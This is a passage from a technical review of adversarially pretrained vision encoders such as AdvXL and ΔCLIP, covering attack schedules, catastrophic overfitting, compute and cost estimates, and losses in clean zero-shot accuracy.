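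AdvXL might benefit from smaller attack steps. Its three-step attack moves each colour value by 4/255 at every step, which is the whole perturbation budget, so a value can only move to the edge of the budget or back. *Blacksmith* (Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2023) compared step sizes for fine-tuning a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with PGD-2 at 8/255. Steps of half the budget gave 90.0% clean and 43.5% robust accuracy, compared with 86.3% and 42.5% for steps of the full budget. Testing smaller steps in AdvXL's final stage would add no computation per image.

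These ablations support the general schedule better than the exact settings of the large models. AdvXL used 84-pixel images and two attack steps in the first stage for its ViT-H/14 and larger ViT-g/14, and neither choice has a published ablation. An 84-pixel image has 36 tokens in these models, and the ViT-B/16 lost three points with that number of tokens. The loss may be smaller for a large encoder, since large encoders tolerated short inputs better in the CLIPA experiments.

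### ΔCLIP's three stages

ΔCLIP follows the same pattern with three stages. The last row of the table is an estimate based on tokens, passes and samples. It excludes the text encoder and the captioning decoder.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image width | 112 pixels | 224 pixels | 336 pixels |
| Tokens per image | 64 | 256 | 576 |
| Attack | PGD-2 | PGD-3 | PGD-4 |
| Budget ε | 4/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
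| Samples | 5.12 billion | 512 million | 128 million |
| Share of image-encoder compute | about 52% | about 28% | about 20% |

An image in stage 3 takes fifteen times as much compute as one in stage 1, so stage 3 uses a fifth of the total compute with 2% of the samples.

Wang and colleagues published no ablation of this schedule. AdvXL's results indirectly support starting at 112 pixels and finishing at full size. They don't support using two attack steps in stage 1, since AdvXL's ViT-B/16 did as well with one step in that stage. Dropping the second step would cut the compute for stage 1 by a third, and for the whole run by about a sixth.

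The 336-pixel stage is there to match the input size of LLaVA-1.5, the multimodal language model in which Wang and colleagues used the encoder. They don't explain why they doubled the attack budget to 8/255, and they don't compare the result with a run that stayed at 4/255. A larger budget should help against larger attacks, but it usually lowers clean accuracy. Someone who only needs robustness at 4/255 could try both budgets on a smaller model first. There is also no published comparison of different sample counts for the three stages.

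### How one-step training collapses

A network trained on one-step attacks can abruptly lose nearly all its accuracy under multi-step PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network trained with the plain fast gradient sign method reached 85.2% clean accuracy but 0.0% under PGD. When the training attack started from a random point within the budget, accuracy under PGD was 44.0%, but it was 0.0% again when the attack also used a step of twice the budget.

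The reason lies in what a one-step attack assumes. If the loss is a straight slope around the image $x$, then for a small change $\delta$

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)^\top \delta$$

and the worst change within the budget is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x))$, which is exactly the one-step attack. If the loss is strongly curved, the gradient at $x$ says little about the loss at the edge of the budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 3.0 after a change of 2/255 and 0.1 again after 4/255. A single step of 4/255 jumps over the peak and lands on a harmless image.

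Training can therefore lower its loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or the loss can become so curved that the one-step attack misses the harmful images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the curvature by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

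Here $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

Even a network with a single layer of four filters can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one filter in such a network had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a filter like this in deep networks.

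They also explained that a random start helps because it makes the average change to the image smaller, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. Shortening the step to 7/255 without any randomness worked equally well. A random start only raised the largest safe budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and the network still collapsed at 10/255.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined why training doesn't recover from catastrophic overfitting. Every 100 batches, Pan saved a network's current weights and a running average of its recent weights. During the collapse, the current weights lost most of their robustness while the average kept its own. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but robustness fell by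 69–77%. Because the loss barely changes along this path, minimizing it does little to move the weights back.

### Whether large vision transformers are at risk

The attack budget is one reason for optimism that training will not collapse. AdvXL and ΔCLIP use a budget of 4/255 for most of their training, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, one of their one-step runs lost its robustness after three epochs.

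The evidence on architecture is mixed. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks and saw no collapse, even at an attack strength of 16/255. They suspected that cutting the image into separate patches helps. Convolutional networks usually process overlapping regions, and when they reduced the overlap in the first layer of a ResNet-18, that network stopped collapsing too. Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie, who later worked on AdvXL, co-wrote the paper.

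Salmani and colleagues found the opposite with the larger ViT-B, which they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, plain one-step training averaged 9.9% robust accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, while PGD-2 reached a steady 43.5%. At 16/255, PGD-2 also sometimes collapsed. They believe their method, which mixes one-step and two-step attacks, has a greater advantage in larger transformers. If one-step training becomes less stable as transformers grow, that would matter for models of AdvXL's size. But their perturbation budgets were at least twice AdvXL's, and none of these experiments used a contrastive loss or web data.

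AdvXL's ablations show no collapse at small scale. A collapsed network would have close to zero robust accuracy under PGD-20, but the ViT-B/16 had 39.3% after one-step training alone and 50.6% with one-step attacks in both stages.

AdvXL's final stage therefore had no collapse to repair in these runs, so they don't show whether it could repair one. It would probably restore some robustness, because it trains against a three-step attack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing collapsed networks, for example by fine-tuning them or reinitializing weights.

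But a later repair would not recover the wasted compute. Pan points out that after a collapse the one-step attack no longer does anything, so the network is in effect training on clean images. If this happened early in the first stage, the final stage would amount to adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary model, which is what adversarial pretraining is meant to improve on. The finished model might still look fairly robust. Wang and colleagues report the web-scale models' accuracy only after the final stage, so their figures don't rule out an early collapse.

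Using two attack steps from the start is a simple precaution against collapse, but it takes 1.5 times as much compute as one-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient-alignment regularizer prevented collapse in their tests but made training take about three times as long. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) avoided collapse with no more compute than one-step training, by adding stronger random noise and not clipping the result to the budget. But its method was among those that collapsed on Salmani and colleagues' ViT-B.

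### Detecting a collapse during a run

A model can lose its robustness without any visible sign in the training loss or clean accuracy. In Pan's experiment, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%. The training program therefore has to test the model regularly on a fixed set of images, using a stronger attack than the one used in training. Wong and colleagues ran this test on a small batch of training images and stopped training when robust accuracy fell. With early stopping, a run that otherwise ended at zero robust accuracy kept 38.9%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

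The test attack needs enough steps to detect the collapse. Pan measured up to 86% accuracy under PGD-3, with a step size of 2/255, on a collapsed network that PGD-10 defeated. A monitor that reuses the three-step attack from AdvXL's final stage could therefore miss the collapse.

Pan's program resets the network to its averaged weights when accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. In 600 epochs of healthy training, the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, and at the start of every collapse it was at least 9.6. In one run, the reset led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run reset one epoch later and ended at 7.9%. The reset doesn't work for plain one-step training, where the averaged weights eventually collapse too. In that case, a team could return to a checkpoint from before the drop and continue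 with more attack steps.

These thresholds come from small networks on small datasets, so a web-scale run would need its own. It would also need more frequent checks, because 5.12 billion samples are only about four epochs of DataComp-1B, and Pan's collapse took 75 batches. Testing 1,000 images with PGD-10 every 100 batches would add only about 0.1% to the number of passes, assuming batches of 32,768 images and PGD-2 training.

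Two other measurements can give warning of a collapse in robustness without class labels. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the ratio of the average loss under PGD to the loss under the one-step attack, which never exceeded 1.05 before the collapse. This ratio is also easy to compute for a contrastive loss on a held-out batch of image-text pairs. Pan tracked the cosine between the training and PGD attack directions, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Neither measurement replaces a full test of saved checkpoints. One of Pan's networks kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images after losing its robustness on the test set.

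## Choosing the scale and paying for it

Small images and weak attacks reduce the compute needed for each training sample, so a team can use a larger model, more varied images or a longer run for the same total compute. AdvXL's experiments give some idea of how much accuracy each of these adds. The compute required is harder to establish, because AdvXL's figures leave out much of the arithmetic and the only published figure for ΔCLIP is the training time.

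### What AdvXL gained from scale

Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL at eight scales, starting from the ViT-B/16 used in the ablations. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255. ImageNet-1K is the standard ImageNet, and ImageNet-21K is a larger version with about 13 million labelled images in 19,000 classes. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations, as counted in the AdvXL paper.

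| Model | Data added to ImageNet-1K | First-stage samples | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
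| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

All eight models trained on ImageNet labels, including the two that first learned from web captions. Each finished training with 38.4 million full-size samples, equal to 30 passes through ImageNet-1K. The table therefore shows how scale improves an ImageNet classifier, and a zero-shot model might gain more or less from scale.

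On ImageNet-1K alone, increasing model size soon does little for robust accuracy. Going from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H took more than three times as much compute and added only 0.2, though clean accuracy still rose by 1.7 points. With ImageNet-21K and a longer first stage, the same step added 2.2 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more data to justify the extra compute. The comparison is slightly uneven because the ViT-H models trained with two attack steps in the first stage and the ViT-L models with one.

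More varied data helped even without longer training. Training ViT-L/16 on 256 million samples from ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4, with no extra compute. Each image appeared about 20 times instead of 200. Tripling the length of the first stage on ImageNet-21K added another 1.4 points of clean and 2.2 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues had found diminishing gains from longer training on ImageNet-1K.

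Several things change at once in the web-scale rows. The second ViT-H/14 model with added data scores 7.7 points higher in robust accuracy than the first, but it also saw 6.5 times as many samples, from a different source, with captions in place of class labels. The table has no ViT-L on DataComp-1B and no ViT-H on LAION-400M, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the data at this scale. Over all eight rows, robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points as compute increased 77-fold, or about 8 points for every tenfold increase, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign of an upper limit.

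A team with a fixed compute budget should move to a large dataset before it moves to the largest model. ViT-L/16 with LAION-400M used nearly the same compute as ViT-H/14 with ImageNet-21K (8.8 and 8.1), and its clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher and its robust accuracy 1.7 points higher. At smaller budgets, ViT-L/16 with the long ImageNet-21K schedule took 40% less compute than ViT-H/14 on ImageNet-1K alone, and its robust accuracy was 3.4 points higher.

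### Vision transformers and ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, held several of the best results in robust ImageNet classification before AdvXL. Wang and colleagues trained it with their two-stage recipe at two scales.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-B | 73.9% | 54.2% |
| with LAION-400M | ViT-L/16 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
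| with LAION-400M | ConvNeXt-L | 77.9% | 58.5% |

ConvNeXt is slightly better than the vision transformer at the small scale and clearly worse at the large one. The two base models have 87 and 89 million weights, but ViT-L has about 300 million to ConvNeXt-L's 198 million and needs nearly twice as much computation per full-size image. Some of ViT-L's advantage may therefore come from its size. The result is still a reasonable argument for using a plain vision transformer in a web-scale run, especially since the published schedules were designed for one.

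### What data does without attacks in training

Web-scale data alone doesn't make a model resistant to PGD, since the original CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs and had no robust accuracy at 2/255. Such data may help a little against cruder changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 published vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, blur, noise, and artistic renderings of the same objects. They used no knowledge of the models' weights and had no limit on the size of the changes, so the results can't be compared with those from PGD or AutoAttack.

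The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. It fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But the larger models had usually also trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they got

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

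with the success rate in percent. DataComp-1B has about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet-1K. On this fit, that difference alone would lower the success rate by only 1.4 points.

The models also differed in architecture, training loss and data quality, so the coefficients describe a pattern among published models and don't predict what one training run would gain. Data quality seems to matter. DINOv2-G had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, and had trained on 142 million curated images without labels or captions. Two models with 155 times as much data came close to that rate, and most CLIP models did worse than expected for the amount of data they used. AdvXL's gain from web data might likewise come from DataComp-1B's filtering as well as its size.

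Synthetic images can also supply the extra data. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, used them to scale up adversarial training on ImageNet and reached 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, half a point above AdvXL's largest model. Their training loss oscillated, which led to overfitting, and they had to change their training strategy to control it. An ImageNet classifier can therefore reach this level of robustness without a billion web images. But the result is for a fixed set of 1,000 classes, so we can infer little from it about zero-shot classification, where the range of captions also matters.

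It is uncertain how far scaling can improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, the usual test bed for this work, the best models in 2024 classified almost every clean image correctly, but their robust accuracy barely exceeded 70%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) derives scaling laws for adversarial training that cover model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic data. Zimmerli and colleagues summarize the result as robust accuracy levelling off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. No one has published a comparable law for contrastive training on web images. AdvXL's eight models are the best guide available, but they are too few and too different to extrapolate from with confidence.

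### The cost of one training step

Counting $k+1$ equal passes for a $k$-step attack is good enough for comparing stages, but it overstates the cost relative to clean training. Consider one layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. The forward pass computes $Wh$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the backward pass has two products to compute:

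$$W^\top g \quad\text{and}\quad g\,h^\top$$

The backward pass computes two gradients at each layer, one for the layer's input, which is passed back to the previous layer, and one for its weights. Each takes about as many multiplications as the layer's forward pass. If a forward pass through the whole network takes $F$ multiplications, an ordinary training step therefore takes about $3F$.

An attack step changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so it needs the forward pass and only the first of the two backward products, which makes $2F$. With $k$ attack steps before the weight update, the ratio to clean training is

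$$\frac{2kF + 3F}{3F} = \frac{2k+3}{3}$$

This ratio is 1.7 for one attack step, 2.3 for two, 3.0 for three, 3.7 for four and 7.7 for ten. If the training program computes the weight gradients during the attack and then throws them away, each attack step takes $3F$ and the ratio goes back up to $k+1$. With two attack steps, that would be 3.0 instead of 2.3, so it is worth checking whether the program does this before a long run.

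Wang and colleagues write in the ΔCLIP paper that adversarial training often adds "5x to 10x more compute". By the formula, five times the compute corresponds to six attack steps, and ten times to 13 or 14. Their figure fits the strong attacks common in research on small datasets, but ΔCLIP used only two to four steps.

### Estimating ΔCLIP's total

ΔCLIP's image encoder, a ViT-H/14, has 32 layers and token vectors of length 1,280. A 112-pixel image gives 64 tokens, so by the formula for one layer, a forward pass needs

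$$32\,\big(12 \cdot 64 \cdot 1280^2 + 2 \cdot 64^2 \cdot 1280\big) \approx 40.6 \text{ billion}$$

multiplications, each followed by an addition. Counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, as chip makers do, the three stages add up as follows.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image width in pixels | 112 | 224 | 336 | |
| Multiplications per forward pass | 40.6 billion | 166 billion | 390 billion | |
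| Samples | 5.12 billion | 512 million | 128 million | 5.76 billion |
| Attack steps | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Cost per sample | 7F | 9F | 11F | |
| Operations, with attacks | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²¹ |
| Operations, without attacks | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.5 × 10²¹ | 0.3 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²¹ |

The attacks make the run take about 2.7 times as much compute as the same run on clean images. That increase is modest for a model that resists attacks, and about half of it comes from the first stage.

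The estimate covers only the image encoder. Running the frozen text encoder once per caption would add about 5%, assuming captions of 77 tokens, the original CLIP's maximum. Wang and colleagues don't give the size of the decoder for the captioning loss, but one as large as the text encoder would add about 15% if training used it only for the weight update, and about 35% if the attack also went through it.

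### A week on a TPU v4-512

Wang and colleagues report that training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod. TPUs are Google's chips for machine learning. The 512 is the number of processor cores, and each chip has two, so Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation lists the v4-512 with 256 chips. A week of training therefore takes 256 chips × 168 hours, or about 43,000 chip-hours.

The same page lists a chip's peak speed as 275 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 256 chips could perform 4.3 × 10²² operations in a week. Based on the estimate for the image encoder, the run used about 13% of that capacity.

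No training run reaches the peak, but well-tuned training of large transformers often gets to 40% or more. Several things could account for the difference. The text encoder and the captioning decoder add work that the estimate leaves out. Programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass. Short sequences of 64 tokens may not keep the chips fully busy, and loading billions of images can slow them down. The reported week might include the clean run that produced the text encoder. The check therefore rules out a gross error in the estimate but can't confirm it precisely. A team that used the chips more efficiently could repeat the run in much less time. At 40% of peak speed, the image encoder's share would take about 14,000 chip-hours.

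### What the chip time costs

A TPU v4 costs $3.22 per chip-hour on demand, according to an unofficial copy of Google's price list on topshot.pages.dev. At that price, ΔCLIP's 43,000 chip-hours cost about $138,000. A one-year commitment lowers the rate to $2.03 and a three-year commitment lowers it to $1.45, which would bring the cost of the same hours down to $87,000 or $62,000. But a committed customer pays for the chips all year round, so these rates don't help a team that needs them for a week.

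Newer chips are cheaper per hour. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists the TPU v6e at $1.35 per chip-hour for jobs that can wait for free capacity. The run would cost about $58,000 if the v6e were no faster than a v4, and the actual cost should be lower because the v6e is two generations newer. Academic teams may pay nothing, since Google's TPU Research Cloud gives researchers free access to TPUs. The AdvXL team thanks the program for its support.

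A clean model of the same architecture can cost far less to train. CLIPA-v2 (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) reports a cost of $10,000 for a ViT-H/14 that saw about 13 billion samples, plus $4,000 for a slightly more accurate version. At the on-demand price, ΔCLIP costs about ten times as much as the more accurate version. By the estimate above, the attacks account for only a factor of 2.7. The rest comes from differences in chips, prices, input sizes and hardware utilization. Comparing two runs on the same machines and schedule would isolate the cost of robustness.

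### What AdvXL's compute figures count

AdvXL's compute column looks like a simple alternative to such estimates, but it needs converting first. Its numbers match the multiplications of one forward pass, times $k+1$, times the number of samples. For the ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1K, a forward pass takes 14.9 billion multiplications at 112 pixels and 61.1 billion at 224, which gives

$$256\text{M} \times 14.9\text{B} \times 2 \;+\; 38.4\text{M} \times 61.1\text{B} \times 4 \;\approx\; 1.7 \times 10^{19}$$

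with M for million and B for billion. The reported figure is 1.7. The other seven rows agree with the same rule to within about 4%.

The rule leaves out the backward passes and counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation. The true number of operations is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{2\,(2k+3)}{k+1}$$

which is 5.0 for one attack step, 4.7 for two and 4.5 for three. Anyone who divides AdvXL's figures by a chip's peak speed will therefore expect a run to finish in less than a quarter of the time it could take at best. With its short 336-pixel stage, the ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B has a reported compute of 39.6 × 10¹⁹, and its true total is about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. This is a third of ΔCLIP's total. About two thirds of the difference comes from the later stages, in which ΔCLIP used many more samples, and the rest from its larger first-stage images (112 pixels instead of 84).

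Two other entries could mislead someone who repeats the work. AdvXL's comparison with earlier models lists the ViT-H/14 with 304 million weights, which is the size of a ViT-L. A ViT-H/14 image encoder has 631 million, and the compute figure fits the larger network. The description of the ablations also gives the length of the final stage as 20 epochs, but the scaling table lists 38.4 million samples for a model with exactly the same accuracy. That is 30 epochs, which fits the compute figure.

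The undercount largely cancels out in ratios of AdvXL's figures, so its main claim about efficiency holds up. The largest model, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights, used 63.4 units of compute, while the most robust earlier model in the comparison, a Swin-L, used 5.3. The ViT-g/14 therefore used about 12 times as much compute and scored 11.4 points higher under AutoAttack. This ratio excludes the training of the CLIPA text encoder that AdvXL started from.

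Wang and colleagues also estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times the compute of their actual run, or roughly 250 times that of the Swin-L. The factor of 20 is correct if "full resolution" means 336 pixels and the ViT-H/14 trains on 5.12 billion samples at that size with three attack steps. Few people would have planned a whole run at 336 pixels, though, and at 224, the more usual training size, the factor is between eight and nine, which is still a large saving.

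### Budgets for smaller runs

ΔCLIP reports a training time of one week, which gives a rough conversion from operations to chip-hours. The table below uses this conversion to estimate the cost of other runs at the on-demand price of $3.22 per chip-hour, assuming that they would use the hardware as efficiently as ΔCLIP did.

| Run | Operations | TPU v4 chip-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE or TeCoA on ViT-L/14, two epochs, PGD-10 | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 75 | $240 |
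| AdvXL, ViT-L/16 with LAION-400M | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 3,300 | $11,000 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 with DataComp-1B | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 14,000 | $45,000 |
| ΔCLIP's schedule without attacks | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 16,000 | $51,000 |
| ΔCLIP | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 43,000 | $138,000 |

These prices could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but the differences between the rows are much larger. Fine-tuning is nearly 600 times cheaper than ΔCLIP, so a team can try it in an afternoon before deciding whether it needs anything more. AdvXL's ViT-L/16 falls between the two, using about a thirteenth of ΔCLIP's compute. It reached 62.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet, six points below the ViT-H/14. A run of this size seems the sensible choice for a first attempt at adversarial pretraining, because it costs around $11,000 and a team could afford to repeat it after a collapse or a bad choice of settings.

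A realistic budget also has to cover the runs before the final one. The clean run for ΔCLIP's text encoder would add at least 16,000 chip-hours if the reported week doesn't already include it. Starting from a finished text encoder avoids this expense. Small trial runs are cheap by comparison. Training AdvXL's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 180 chip-hours, so ten trial runs of that size would cost about $6,000.

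## Measuring how much clean zero-shot accuracy is lost

Adversarially pretrained ΔCLIP scores 74.8% zero-shot on unaltered ImageNet photographs, about 7 points below the 81.8% of a non-robust model of the same size trained on the same web images. OpenAI's best CLIP model is only slightly ahead of ΔCLIP on ImageNet, at 76.6%, and slightly behind it on nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet, averaging 72.7% to ΔCLIP's 73.0%. But the comparison with OpenAI's model understates the loss in accuracy, because ΔCLIP is larger and was trained on newer data.

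Over $D$ datasets, the gap is the average difference

$$G = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big(a_d^{\text{base}} - a_d^{\text{rob}}\big)$$

where $a_d^{\text{rob}}$ is the robust model's clean accuracy on dataset $d$ and $a_d^{\text{base}}$ is that of a non-robust baseline. The result depends heavily on which baseline and which datasets go into the formula.

### ΔCLIP, OpenAI's CLIP and the fine-tuned models

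Wang and colleagues evaluated all the models below on complete test sets with the same sentence templates. ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14, and the others are ViT-L/14s. CLIP-336 and ΔCLIP take 336-pixel images. TeCoA and FARE started from the 224-pixel CLIP in the first column.

| Clean accuracy, % | CLIP-224 | CLIP-336 | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
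| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 62.2 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 40.6 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8 | 89.1 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 74.4 | 80.2 | 91.3 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 71.7 | 47.6 | 53.4 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 54.2 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 80.7 | 84.7 | 78.4 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 79.4 | 50.2 | 70.5 | 37.8 | 63.8 | 91.7 |
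| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.3 | 55.7 | 44.4 | 49.8 | 38.0 | 43.8 | 60.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 61.4 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 37.8 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.6 | 33.3 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 11.8 | 22.0 | 40.3 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 | 38.4 | 58.0 | 77.0 |
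| Pets | 93.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 76.1 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| Average of the last nine | 72.7 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 56.6 | 73.0 |

ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set for the same classes as ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that an ordinary ImageNet classifier got wrong. ImageNet-R has paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings.

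On the nine other datasets, fine-tuning at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points with FARE and 25 points with TeCoA. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) also reports that these methods severely reduce clean accuracy, by about 20% over 16 datasets. ΔCLIP shows no such loss compared with OpenAI's models, and it beats CLIP-336 on eight of the fifteen datasets.

The averages are equal, but results on individual datasets differ widely in both directions. ΔCLIP trails CLIP-336 by 31 points on ImageNet-A, 24 on EuroSAT and 8 on ObjectNet, and leads by 12 on Stanford Cars and 7 on both aircraft and sketches. The lead on cars probably comes from the training data. A non-robust ViT-L/14 that OpenCLIP trained on LAION-400M scores 89.6% on cars, also beating OpenAI's model, although its ImageNet accuracy is only 72.8%.

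ΔCLIP does even better at retrieval, where the model finds the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Flickr30k, like COCO, is a collection of photographs with human-written captions.

| First result correct, % | CLIP-224 | CLIP-336 | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, image to caption | 56.4 | 58.0 | 40.3 | 53.6 | 32.9 | 45.9 | 68.4 |
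| COCO, caption to image | 36.5 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 38.6 | 27.8 | 34.2 | 49.2 |
| Flickr30k, image to caption | 85.1 | 87.4 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 58.5 | 77.6 | 90.7 |
| Flickr30k, caption to image | 65.3 | 67.3 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 75.5 |

ΔCLIP scores 3 to 12 points higher than CLIP-336 on all four measures. FARE² is slightly better at finding images than the CLIP model it started from, so robust training doesn't always harm retrieval. FARE⁴'s score of 54.0% for finding Flickr30k images may be a misprint, because it is 14.5 points below FARE²'s, while the same difference on COCO is 4.4 points.

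### ImageNet scores that are not zero-shot

TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so its ImageNet score is that of a supervised classifier. On ImageNet, TeCoA² beats the CLIP model it came from by 4.6 points, and TeCoA⁴ scores 74.9% to ΔCLIP's 74.8%. But on the nine other datasets, TeCoA² is 18 points worse than the original CLIP, and TeCoA⁴ is 25 points worse than ΔCLIP.

FARE trains on ImageNet's photographs, though without labels. FARE⁴ lost 4.7 points on ImageNet and more than three times as many on the nine other datasets. An ImageNet score therefore understates the loss for both fine-tuning methods. Testing on the ImageNet variants only partly corrects this, because they use ImageNet's classes. TeCoA² still scores slightly higher than the original CLIP on ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same classes.

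AdvXL's best clean accuracy on ImageNet, 83.9%, is not a zero-shot result, because Wang and colleagues also trained the model on ImageNet's labels. It is higher than the 81.8% of the non-robust ViT-H/14, but that doesn't show that adversarial training preserves clean accuracy. To measure how much accuracy AdvXL lost, one would have to compare it with a non-robust classifier trained in the same two stages.

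Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a way to test AdvXL on other classes. They trained a matrix $W$ to turn AdvXL's image vector $\phi_r(x)$ in the same direction as the vector $\phi_c(x)$ from the original CLIP, by minimizing

$$1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

averaged over a batch of images. They could then compare the converted vectors with CLIP's text vectors. This is a useful check on what the encoder still represents, and AdvXL did far better on it than encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. But the accuracy also depends on how well $W$ reproduces CLIP's vectors, and AdvXL has still seen ImageNet's labels. Malik and colleagues also used two AdvXL models from before the ImageNet stage, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H. Anyone who tests these with the text encoder they were trained to match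 could get a second estimate of the zero-shot gap, independent of ΔCLIP.

### A baseline of the same size, trained on the same images

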